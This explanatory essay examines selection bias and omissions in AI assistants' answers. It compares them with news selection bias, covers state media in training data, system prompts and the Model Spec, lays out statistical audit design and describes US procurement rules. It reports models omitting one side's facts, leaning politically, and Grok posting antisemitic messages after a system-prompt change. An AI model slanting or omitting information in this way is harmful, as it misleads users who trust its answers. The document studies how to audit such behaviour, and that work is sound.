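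### Reviewing answer keys

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap outside medicine. They gave models answer keys meant to list every word that fits a definition, using the lexical database WordNet as the standard. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and others had two correct words deleted. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

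Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, caught 71 percent of the wrong additions but only 10 percent of the deletions. The larger 72B version caught 86 percent of the additions and 38 percent of the deletions. But it also suggested an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to each correct key, compared with 1.1 for the smaller model. Some of these may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, but the larger model probably found more of the missing words partly because it suggested more words.

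A second test removed the doubt about synonyms by giving the reviewer, GPT-5.1, 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it could check every word. It restored 64 percent of the deleted words, but it also proposed additions to 54 percent of the keys that were already complete. After subtracting false alarms, Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that it could detect wrong entries (30 percentage points) but not missing ones (9 points, which could be chance).

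They attribute the difference to what a reviewer can question. A wrong word is on the page, so the reviewer only has to judge whether it belongs. To find a missing word, the reviewer has to think of it first. Even a reviewer who could judge any single word perfectly would have to consider every possible word to know that the key was complete. Repeated reviews that only remove errors therefore make a key more accurate without filling its gaps. Several rounds of fact-checking could do the same to an AI assistant's answer.

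Judges can also overlook missing steps in an argument. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), researchers deleted a required calculation from worked solutions and asked judges whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78 to 99 percent of these solutions, and the largest judge passed 95 percent. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because a judge could reasonably answer yes if the missing step was easy to infer.

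### Do people miss omissions too?

People don't seem to have the same imbalance. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues summarise, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Their overall detection rate was low, similar to that of the list-based methods. But for judging which kind of error is more common, a review that misses both equally often is fairer than one that catches most false statements and few omissions.

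The comparison is only indicative, because the physicians and the LLM judges worked on different tasks. Expertise probably matters a great deal too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess AI answers about papers they had written. The scientists noticed incomplete answers without a checklist. One answer about testing a microphone array was accurate but never mentioned the main test, and the expert spotted this at once. An author already knows what a good answer should contain, whereas a reviewer who knew less about the subject might have found nothing wrong with this one.

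### What changes when there is no transcript

The step-by-step method depends on the transcript, which determines the facts a note could include. Models are good at extracting these facts. In a check on consultations the researchers wrote themselves, the first step recovered 646 of the 650 facts people had listed.

A question such as "Are vaccines safe?" has no transcript to check the answer against. If a judge has to list the relevant facts from memory, that list may also have gaps. When Chen and colleagues asked models for every word with a given meaning, even the 72B model produced only 58 percent of those in WordNet. Reasoning helps when a simple rule defines the list. It raised GPT-5.1's score for picking out the words that fit such a rule from 0.67 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But no such rule defines the important facts about vaccine safety. A judge may also miss the same facts as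 the assistant, just as models writing literature reviews tended to choose the same papers.

The method is easier to apply to answers based on a web search, because the judge can take its list of facts from the pages the assistant retrieved. That list would leave out any fact missing from all of those pages, so an audit of open questions needs a list from another source.

Someone also has to decide which facts matter. Even for medical consultations, two models grading the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more often than chance. Written criteria improved agreement considerably. Without importance grades, the method would flag far too many notes, because a good note leaves out many minor facts. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to moderately important facts, it flagged 35.7 percent of the clean notes. Most doctors would agree that a drug allergy is critical, but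 people on opposite sides of a political dispute often disagree about which facts are critical.

A judge that misses most omissions can still show which side has more of them, as long as it misses the same share on each side. The assistant in the earlier example left out one fact for side A and seven for side B. Over 100 such answers, a judge that found a quarter of the omissions on each side would report about 25 for A and 175 for B. Both totals would be far too low, but the ratio would be correct. If the judge found half of A's missing facts and only a quarter of B's, it would report 50 and 175, and the assistant would look half as lopsided as it is. Before comparing a judge's totals for the two sides, an auditor could delete known facts from both sides of some complete answers and check whether the judge finds the same share of each.

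## Does the comparison with news fail because a model has no editorial intent?

An editor who keeps vaccine recalls off the front page knows about the recalls and has a reason to omit them. A language model has no party to help or readers to win over, and it generates an answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. So when a researcher says a model has "selection bias" or calls an omission "soft censorship", the terms seem to imply a person doing the selecting, and there may not be one.

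The objection has substance because an editor's aims connect one omission with the next. Someone who has seen a newspaper bury news of three product recalls has good reason to expect it to bury a fourth. If nothing similar connects a model's omissions, a bias found on one set of questions might not appear on another.

Much selection bias in the news doesn't come from editors' aims, and readers miss the same facts whether it does or not. If all of it did, the comparison with AI assistants would be weaker. Some journalists do describe selection as a matter of aims. National Review's *The Real Bias at NPR* (2024), an opinion piece by a former assignment editor at a public-television news programme, argues that decisions about what to cover are in effect attempts to set the country's political agenda. Fox News emphasises immigration and big-city crime, for example, while the US public radio network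 NPR emphasises transgender rights and racial injustice.

### News selection without an agenda

The National Review piece draws on the sociologist Herbert Gans, who wrote that journalists must choose from "many millions" of activities. When Gans studied American television news, there were only three half-hour network newscasts, and they carried much the same stories. Their journalists may have shared some political assumptions, but they also shared habits of judging what makes a good story.

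In 1965, the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed the selection habits now known as news values. They argued that an event is more likely to become foreign news if it is sudden, negative or involves a powerful country. These preferences can slant coverage by themselves. A vaccine recall happens in a day, while a fall in hospital admissions takes months, so an editor with no opinion about vaccines could still report more setbacks than successes.

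In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) measured how much news coverage of a disaster depends on what else is happening at the time. They checked whether the main American television networks had covered each of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States from 1968 to 2002. The Olympics provided a useful test because their timing is unrelated to how serious a disaster is. The networks covered about 10 percent of the disasters, and the Olympics lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by about 5 percentage points.

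Two storms in India show how this can happen. In May 1999, a storm there reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting extensively but didn't mention the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size.

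These omissions affected who received relief, though nobody at the networks had to want that outcome. The victims of the earlier storm received US government relief and those of the later one did not. For disasters that were borderline newsworthy, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, although the margin of error is wide. In a passage that the blog post *not surprising and yet* (2007) reproduces, they calculate that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

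The Olympics crowd out whichever disasters happen at the time, so they are not quite an example of selection bias. But the same study also found gaps that consistently favor some types of disaster and some regions. To have the same chance of coverage, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe.

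Editors did choose each of these stories, as a defender of the objection could point out, but they need not have chosen the overall pattern. An editor can have a sensible reason for every decision (there is no film of the drought, viewers want to hear about the shooting) without ever deciding that African deaths should count for less.

### Can there be bias without a chooser?

A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is biased, even though it has no intent. Selection bias likewise needs only a recurring lean. Researchers can measure it without knowing anyone's motives, as Groeling did when he studied which polls the networks aired.

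"Censorship" is harder to defend because many readers will take it to imply intent. Noels and colleagues don't use it that way, although they first define it as the deliberate restriction of a model's output. When the cause is unknown, "omission" is a safer label.

### How training text affects what a model says

An assistant's omissions have causes even if the model has no aims, and some of those causes are human decisions. The first cause is the text the model learns from. If news outlets neglect droughts in Africa, a model trained on their articles will presumably say less about those droughts.

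In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training text, mainly using Chinese state media. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Matches made up about 3 to 24 percent of the documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so excluding those sites would have left most of this material in the dataset.

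The researchers then gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news about the same topics and a random sample of Chinese web text had weaker effects. The researchers also asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer described China as a democracy.

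Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions about Chinese politics, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance.

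The researchers also tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Compared with answers in English, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and the companies' training data are secret, so no single study proves that state media caused the difference. But the Llama experiment shows that state media could have this effect. Waight and colleagues also repeated three of their six studies with newer models and found the same results.

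The evidence on omission is less direct, because the researchers measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer might leave out a criticism, soften it or deny it. However, they point out that censorship removes critical text from the web as well as adding official text, which gives a model less criticism to learn from. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research that comes closer to showing omission. In that research, even Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when in Traditional Chinese.

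People's intentions play a part, though not necessarily the developers'. Chinese officials wanted to influence readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the effect on models has so far been unintentional. They warn that governments could start influencing models on purpose.

### Training by ratings

After a model has learned from this text, developers often have people rate sample answers, then train the model to produce answers like the highest-rated ones. Suppose raters slightly prefer vaccine answers that don't mention a rare side effect, because those answers sound calmer. The model could learn to leave the side effect out, even though each rater judged only one answer at a time and nobody decided that users shouldn't know about it.

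A developer could also deliberately train a model to avoid the same fact, and the answers might look identical. A refusal sometimes provides evidence of a decision, which a silent omission rarely does. Noels and colleagues assume that an error message, or the same refusal repeated word for word in reply to different questions, comes from a separate filter that someone set up to block certain content. They found these error messages from DeepSeek and Gemini, and word-for-word refusals from Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT.

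### Written instructions and company policy

Developers also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In July 2025, xAI used Grok's system prompt to instruct the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. It also instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the second instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Waight and colleagues mention another case, in which xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a specific political topic.

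This instruction to Grok is the closest parallel to an editor setting an editorial line. Someone decided how Grok should treat a whole class of sources, and the instruction applied to a huge number of conversations at once. A newspaper owner who wanted the same effect would need many journalists to carry out the policy.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published policy on how its models should behave. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives, and described refusing to discuss a topic as "a form of agenda". So OpenAI itself has described a model's behaviour in terms of intent.

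The October 2026 version relies more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. That seems sensible, since nobody could write a rule for every fact that a good answer should include. But it may make omissions harder to trace. If a model leaves something out because of a rule, an auditor can point to the rule, whereas its judgement about relevance comes from its training as a whole.

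The intentions of developers and users also matter, along with OpenAI's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build applications direct the model within them, and users direct its work subject to both. A vaccine manufacturer could build a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model and tell it to talk only about bookings. An audit of ChatGPT wouldn't reveal what that chatbot leaves out.

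A company's stated intentions are weak evidence of what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) pledges not to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". The pledge is worth having, but it covers only deliberate bias, and only in system messages. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A model can therefore leave out one side's facts even when its developer doesn't want it to.

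### Search results and short answers

When an assistant searches the web, its answer also depends on what it can find and read. The five models in the Senate election study searched for different things and cited different sources. Publishers also affect what an assistant can read. Waight and colleagues note that traditional high-quality publishers are making their material harder to access, while state-owned outlets often have no paywall. They are concerned mainly with training text, but a search tool that can read only free pages would have much the same problem. Each publisher may only want to protect its income, but together their decisions could increase governments' share of the information available to assistants.

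A length limit can turn a mild preference into a serious omission. Suppose an assistant knows ten facts for each side of a question and usually mentions four of side A's facts before any of side B's. An answer with room for all 20 facts would be complete, though in a slightly odd order, but one with room for only four would usually leave out side B entirely. The person who set the limit may have wanted only to save money or spare users a long read.

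### When intent does matter

Blame depends heavily on intent. A developer who orders a model to hide a vaccine's side effects has done something worse than one whose model omits them because raters happened to prefer calm answers. But the difference shrinks once the second developer learns about the omission, because a developer who could easily correct it and doesn't has in effect chosen to keep it.

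Legal duties differ in how much they depend on intent. Noels and colleagues point out that Chinese regulations require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", so a Chinese developer that omits criticism of the government may be doing so deliberately, but under legal pressure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which they could presumably create without meaning to. It is less clear whether one-sided omissions would count as such a risk.

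Duties can also depend on the source's role. The National Review piece accepts that private outlets are entitled to promote whatever they consider important, but argues that NPR owes the public a broader selection because it receives taxpayer money. People could similarly disagree about whether a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has duties that a small political magazine doesn't.

In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) argue that AI companies have a new kind of power over political information. Social media companies mostly sort what other people have written, while AI companies generate the text themselves. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini in the last two weeks before the 2024 US election, found potential harms, including omissions, and concluded that voluntary safeguards were failing. If they are right about the companies' role, someone is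 still responsible for an omission even though the model has no intent. The company that built and released the model is an obvious candidate.

To fix an omission, a developer needs to know its cause, and intent is only part of the cause. Removing a bad instruction from a system prompt takes minutes. A problem in the training text is much harder to correct. Recent work cited by Waight and colleagues suggests that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular texts without damaging the model. If the search tool can't read certain publishers' articles, the developer may have to negotiate with those publishers.

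The objection is most convincing on prediction. If a researcher knows that an editor wants to help one party, they can guess how the newspaper will treat future stories. The finding that an assistant leaned left on 50 questions, alone, supports a weaker guess about the next 50, especially if they are on a different subject. The lean could come from a few unusual search results or from how the researcher worded the questions.

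But a known cause can support predictions even when nobody intended the effect. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if state-controlled text was influencing models, the models should show the same pattern in the languages of other countries with little press freedom, and on average they did. Knowing an editor's politics may not help much in predicting a choice that depends on the Olympics. Auditors who find a lean should therefore be cautious about extending it to untested topics until they have some evidence of why it occurs.

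### Differences that may matter more

A newspaper publishes an edition that anyone can buy and a library can keep for a century. An assistant writes a new answer for each conversation, and normally only the user and the company can see it. An outside researcher can't collect everything ChatGPT told people about vaccines last week the way Galeazzi and colleagues collected outlets' posts. They have to choose questions to ask instead, and a poor choice can miss a lean that real users encounter every day.

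Answers also depend on who is asking. Timoneda found in an experiment that whether some assistants would discuss abortion depended on the user's politics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the new Model Spec's advice on context and user history as adjusting to the available information about the user without overgeneralising, and working it in silently or naturally where possible. This can improve an answer, since a pregnant woman who asks about vaccines needs different facts from a healthy man of 20. But users can't easily tell what the assistant would have told somebody else.

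Tailoring can mislead everyone without producing an overall lean, which a newspaper that prints a single edition can't do. Suppose a disputed question has ten equally strong facts on each side, and an assistant gives users nine facts for the side they already favour and three for the other. If half the users favour each side, the average answer contains six facts for each and looks balanced. But if each fact doubles or halves the odds, as in the earlier examples, every trusting user's odds shift by a factor of 64 towards the view they already held.

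Assistants also change faster than most newspapers. The *Los Angeles Times* kept its tilt in economic coverage for years, so a study of one decade could help readers understand the next. A company can replace a model within months or change its system prompt in an afternoon. *Nature* received Waight and colleagues' paper in October 2024 and accepted it in April 2026, by which time GPT-3.5 was long out of date. Companies may also withdraw an old model altogether, which would stop anyone from checking a study against it as they could with a newspaper's back issues.

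Users can ask again, which gives them a clear advantage over newspaper readers. How much this helps depends on why a fact was missing. Suppose an assistant leaves out a side effect in 30 percent of its answers, at random. If a user asks three times in separate conversations, the chance that all three answers omit it is only 2.7 percent. But if the side effect is missing from the training text and from the pages the assistant can search, all three will omit it, and the user may become more confident that there is nothing to worry about. A follow-up question such as "What are the risks?" works better, but the user has to think of it.

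Assistants are easier to experiment on than news outlets. An auditor can ask an assistant the same question a hundred times, then change only the language, the length limit or the user's stated politics and ask it a hundred times more. Nobody can rerun May 1999 without the school shooting to see whether the networks would have covered the Indian storm, so Eisensee and Strömberg needed more than 5,000 disasters and 18 Olympic Games to estimate the effect of competing news.

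If the model is open, researchers can also change its training, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama. They usually can't do this with a closed model, so they may be able to show that an omission recurs and which questions trigger it, but not whether anyone intended it.

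## How could an audit measure selection bias in an AI assistant?

An audit that combined a list of the facts an answer could have included with a count of what is missing on each side could have six steps:

1. Choose a sample of the questions that people really ask.
2. For each question, compile a reference list of relevant facts from several independent sources, and record which side each fact supports.
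3. Grade the importance of each fact before seeing any answers.
4. Ask the assistant each question several times, in separate conversations.
5. Check each answer for each important fact.
6. Compare the share of facts mentioned on each side, across all the questions.

### Choosing the questions and the facts

The usual formulas for a test's margin of error treat its questions as a random draw from a much larger set, as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). An auditor who picks forty questions on which an assistant is already notorious can measure its lean only on those questions. Auditors can get ordinary questions from search logs or by asking people. In a study described in Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked survey respondents what else they would ask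 the models and added some of those questions to the test.

The auditor should also test the product that people use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* put 50 questions on topics sensitive for Meta to Meta's chatbot and to other models. The chatbot's answers differed from the other models' answers in nearly every category, while Llama 4, the openly released version of the same model, did not stand out.

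The reference list is the hardest part. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, accept that it is practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts that an answer should contain. They start from a collection of texts about the question, have a language model break these into single facts and drop the irrelevant ones, and then calculate:

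comprehensiveness = facts covered / (facts covered + facts missing)

To detect a lean, an auditor would have to calculate this separately for each side.

For a question about a new vaccine, the texts might include the regulator's register of side effects, the trial reports, hospital data and a critics' group's submissions. For political questions, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' positions with parties' votes on motions in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, so the researchers did not have to write the standard themselves. This method measures the models' stance rather than what they omit, but speeches from the same debates could supply the facts that each party considers most important.

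People from both sides of an issue should use written criteria to grade how important each fact is. They should do this before reading the assistant's answers, because someone who has just read a fluent answer may find the facts in it more important than the facts it left out.

### Checking the answers

A language model can do the checking if it judges each fact separately and the auditor has confirmed that it detects omissions equally well on both sides. Fixing the list of facts in advance also reduces the number of checks. The most detailed method that Dejl and colleagues tested compares the facts in the texts with those in the answer and with one another, which takes 1,180 comparisons per answer when there are 20 facts in each. A fixed list of 20 facts requires only 20 checks per answer, or 8,000 for forty questions asked ten times each.

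It takes less work to ask judges for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), several LLM judges vote on whether an answer shows "selection bias", defined as omitting one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. The judges receive a factual summary of a relevant event to compare the answer with. But a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish an answer that omits one important fact from one that omits nine.

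### A worked example

Forty questions with ten important facts on each side give 400 facts per side. Suppose an assistant mentions 300 of side A's facts and 200 of side B's. (If the auditor asks each question ten times, a fact that appears in four of the ten answers counts as 0.4.)

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 300 | 200 |
| Not mentioned | 100 | 200 |
| Share mentioned | 75% | 50% |
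| Odds of a mention | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The odds ratio is (300/100) / (200/200) = 3, where 1 would mean no lean. The assistant is one and a half times as likely, not three times as likely, to mention one of A's facts as one of the other side's, since the rates are 75 percent and 50 percent. The lopsided assistant discussed earlier, which mentioned nine of ten facts for one side and three of ten for the other, has an odds ratio of 21.

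### Why the uncertainty depends on the questions

If the 800 facts were independent, the gap of 25 percentage points would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 31 points. But facts in the same answer are not independent, because an answer that takes side A's view of the question will probably mention many of A's facts and few of B's.

The better method is to calculate the gap for each question and see how much the forty gaps vary. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √40. The next table shows three ways an assistant could reach the same totals of 300 and 200.

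| Facts mentioned per question | 95% interval for the gap, by question |
|---|---|
| 8 for A and 5 for B on 20 questions; 7 and 5 on the other 20 | 23 to 27 points |
| All 10 for A and none for B on 10 questions; equal numbers on the other 30 | 11 to 39 points |
| All 10 for A and none for B on 20 questions; 5 and 10 on the other 20 | 1 to 49 points |

The first assistant has a small, consistent lean, and the calculation that ignores questions makes that lean look less certain than it is. The third assistant leans heavily one way on half the questions and the other way on the rest, so another forty questions might well show a much smaller gap. The second assistant's whole lean comes from ten questions. If all ten are about immigration, they are closer to one observation than to ten, so the auditor should group the questions by topic.

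Miller reports results for Anthropic models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

Asking the same questions more often doesn't solve the problem. With ten answers to each question, the naive margin of error falls from about 6 points to 2, although the auditor has only learned more about the same forty questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey research called the design effect:

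design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike answers to the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). If *n* is 10 and ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 6.4, so 400 answers carry about as much information as 63 independent ones.

In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two-thirds. After the first few repeats, an auditor usually gains more from new questions. Still, a few repeats let the auditor distinguish a fact that the assistant sometimes omits from one it never mentions.

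Forty questions are probably too few. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual formulas for grouped data need about 50 groups. *Position* (2025) argues against standard error bars for small tests and favours a Bayesian method that models the groups directly. If the gaps vary as much as in the second row of the table, an auditor would need about 150 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point lean.

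*evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates standard errors for grouped questions, estimates how many questions a test needs, and adjusts for the number of comparisons. An audit of six assistants involves 15 pairwise comparisons. Without that adjustment, if the comparisons were independent and the assistants did not differ, there would still be a 54 percent chance of at least one apparently significant difference.

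### Answer length and follow-up questions

If the auditor asks for very short answers, the assistant might mention only 60 of A's facts and 22 of B's. The gap falls from 25 percentage points to 9.5, but the odds ratio is still 3. An auditor who looked only at percentage points would conclude that short answers are fairer. The odds ratio may also change with length if the assistant tends to give A's facts first. An audit should therefore test several lengths, including the default, and compare assistants at similar lengths.

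*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) is probably the closest existing tool to the audit described here. It tests eight models on 28 contested topics under six length conditions, and scores the coverage, priority and elaboration of the arguments in each response. All eight models leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones, by all three measures. The study also points out that a response can include both sides' arguments and still give them very unequal emphasis, which counting facts would miss. In the 75/50 example, a fact that gets half a sentence counts as much as one that gets a paragraph.

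Follow-up questions help to show why facts are missing. After each answer, the auditor could ask, "Is there anything else I should know?" If the totals for A and B rise to 340 and 320, the odds ratio falls to about 1.4, and the assistant had most of B's facts available but put A's first. If the totals rise only to 320 and 210, the odds ratio increases to 3.6, and asking for more does not correct the imbalance.

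The first answer should still count more, because many users will stop there. If one user in five asked the follow-up, and the follow-up raised the totals to 340 and 320, users would on average see 77 percent of A's facts and 56 percent of B's.

### What would a fair answer contain?

The worked example gives each side ten important facts, which assumes a standard of fairness. An auditor could choose from at least five such standards, and some people would defend each one.

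| Standard | What a fair assistant would do | Who might defend it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Give both sides the same coverage | Political parties, and companies with customers on both sides | False balance when the evidence is lopsided |
| Proportion to evidence | Cover each side according to the strength of its evidence | Scientists and public health agencies | People dispute the evidence, and it can't settle questions of value |
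| Proportion to public support | Cover parties or views in line with polls or votes | Large parties and election broadcasters | It favours whoever is already popular |
| Agreement among systems | Cover what most other assistants cover | Auditors who have no agreed list | It hides what all the systems omit |
| Expert judgement | Cover what specialists consider important | Professional bodies, and raters that use expert panels | Someone has to choose the experts |

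The problem with equal treatment is easiest to see on a factual question. Suppose there are 18 important facts against the claim that a vaccine causes a certain disease, and two in favour. An answer that mentions two facts on each side covers only 11 percent of the case against the claim and all of the case for it, even though it looks balanced. An answer with nine facts against the claim and one in favour covers half of each case.

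Comparing shares instead of counts avoids this mistake, but only if the list reflects the evidence. If the auditor insists on ten facts per side, they have to drop eight strong facts from one side and add eight weak ones to the other. An assistant that sensibly ignores the weak ones will then appear biased.

Equal treatment makes more sense when people agree on the facts and disagree about values. Hall gives the death penalty as an example. According to Harrison, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or possible deterrence, and Americans who read the answer saw it as left-leaning. These readers were among more than 10,000 people who rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left.

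Readers could notice what was missing from that answer because the arguments about the death penalty are familiar. They would be much worse at judging an answer that left out a side effect they had never heard of. Hall also warns that neutrality is "not a panacea", since what people perceive as neutral may be factually wrong.

A standard of coverage in proportion to public support suits questions about parties better than questions of fact. Even for parties, a standard based on seats in parliament would preserve the status quo, as Damião and colleagues observe. For example, a party founded after the last election would be entitled to no mentions.

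Researchers compared systems with one another to measure bias before AI assistants existed. Damião and colleagues describe early research that measured a search engine's bias by its distance from the average of several engines. This method is good at finding bias peculiar to one company. To check this, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* trained a small model on mixtures of DeepSeek's and Claude's answers to questions about China. The model moved further from the comparison group as DeepSeek's share of the mixture increased.

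The same method would detect no selection bias in the worked example if every other assistant mentioned the same 300 facts on one side and 200 on the other. The agreed list would contain exactly those facts, so the assistant would score 100 percent on both sides. This could realistically happen, since the eight models in the salience study all leaned the same way.

The best standard is probably the strength of the evidence for factual questions and equal treatment for disputes about values. Agreement among systems is useful for a first screening. Many questions mix facts and values, so an auditor could report results under two standards and show whether the lean appears under both.

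### Who would set the standard?

AI companies have the money and access to run large audits, and some already do. OpenAI chose which five forms of bias to test for, wrote the questions and graded the answers with its own model. Its researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they found (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*). They may be right, but a company is poorly placed to settle the question by itself. Outside raters don't have to defend a model, though some sell ratings or other products to the industry. They may also share ideas about quality with one another, as raters of news outlets do.

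Governments can require companies to hand over documents, but officials have a stake in how assistants describe them. The United States has gone furthest on this question through its federal purchasing rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

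The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put the order into practice with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models. They must also ask vendors for basic documents, and may request more, including system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One test the memo suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which resembles Anthropic's method. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

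The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 revising its own contract clause. Its June draft would have required contractors to "ensure" that models complied with the principles. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the draft would also have allowed unannounced tests on benchmarks that the government did not have to disclose in advance.

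The final clause is milder. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually and prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's summary, notes that formal rulemaking will follow. Harper reports that Pentagon guidance issued the next day treats compliance with the executive order as mandatory.

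These rules could easily miss selection bias. An omitted fact doesn't count as "unsolicited ideological content" because it isn't in the answer. The ban on building in partisan judgements applies only to what developers do intentionally, so it wouldn't cover a lean that came from the training text. A test for "bias" could include omissions, but only if the government chose to look for them and had a list of facts to compare answers with.

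The vague wording also gives officials a lot of discretion. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still use the clause to put political pressure on vendors, though less easily than with the earlier drafts. A later administration could use the same words to test for the opposite ideology.

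### Published lists and rival lists

McSherry's objection applies to private auditors too. Whoever writes a reference list decides which questions to ask, which facts are important and which side each fact supports, so the list itself could have selection bias. Even if everything on it were true, a biased author could make a fair assistant look slanted or a slanted one look fair.

Someone has to choose which facts go on the list, but an auditor can publish it along with its sources, the importance grades, the assistant's answers and the verdict on each fact. Readers can then add any fact they think is missing and recalculate the result, which they couldn't do with only a single neutrality score.

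The auditor can also ask supporters of A and supporters of B to each list ten important facts per side for all forty questions, then check the same stored answers against both lists. If the assistant mentions 75 percent of A's facts and 50 percent of B's on one list, and 80 and 45 percent on the other, it leans towards A on both. If the second list instead gives 55 and 60 percent, the result depends on who wrote the list, and the auditor should report that.

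Each group would be tempted to add obscure facts for its own side, to make the assistant seem to neglect that side. A lean towards A on the list written by A's supporters would therefore be hard to dismiss. Both groups could still miss the same facts, and the overlap between their lists would allow a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many.

If an auditor publishes its lists, a company could train its model to mention the facts on them. The secret benchmarks in the GSA's June draft would have prevented this, but contractors would have learned what was in them only if the government used the results against them. An auditor needs to keep a list secret only until the assistant has answered. The auditor could give a sealed copy to a third party beforehand, collect the answers, publish everything, and write new questions for the next round. The sealed copy would also prove that nobody changed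 the list after seeing the answers.
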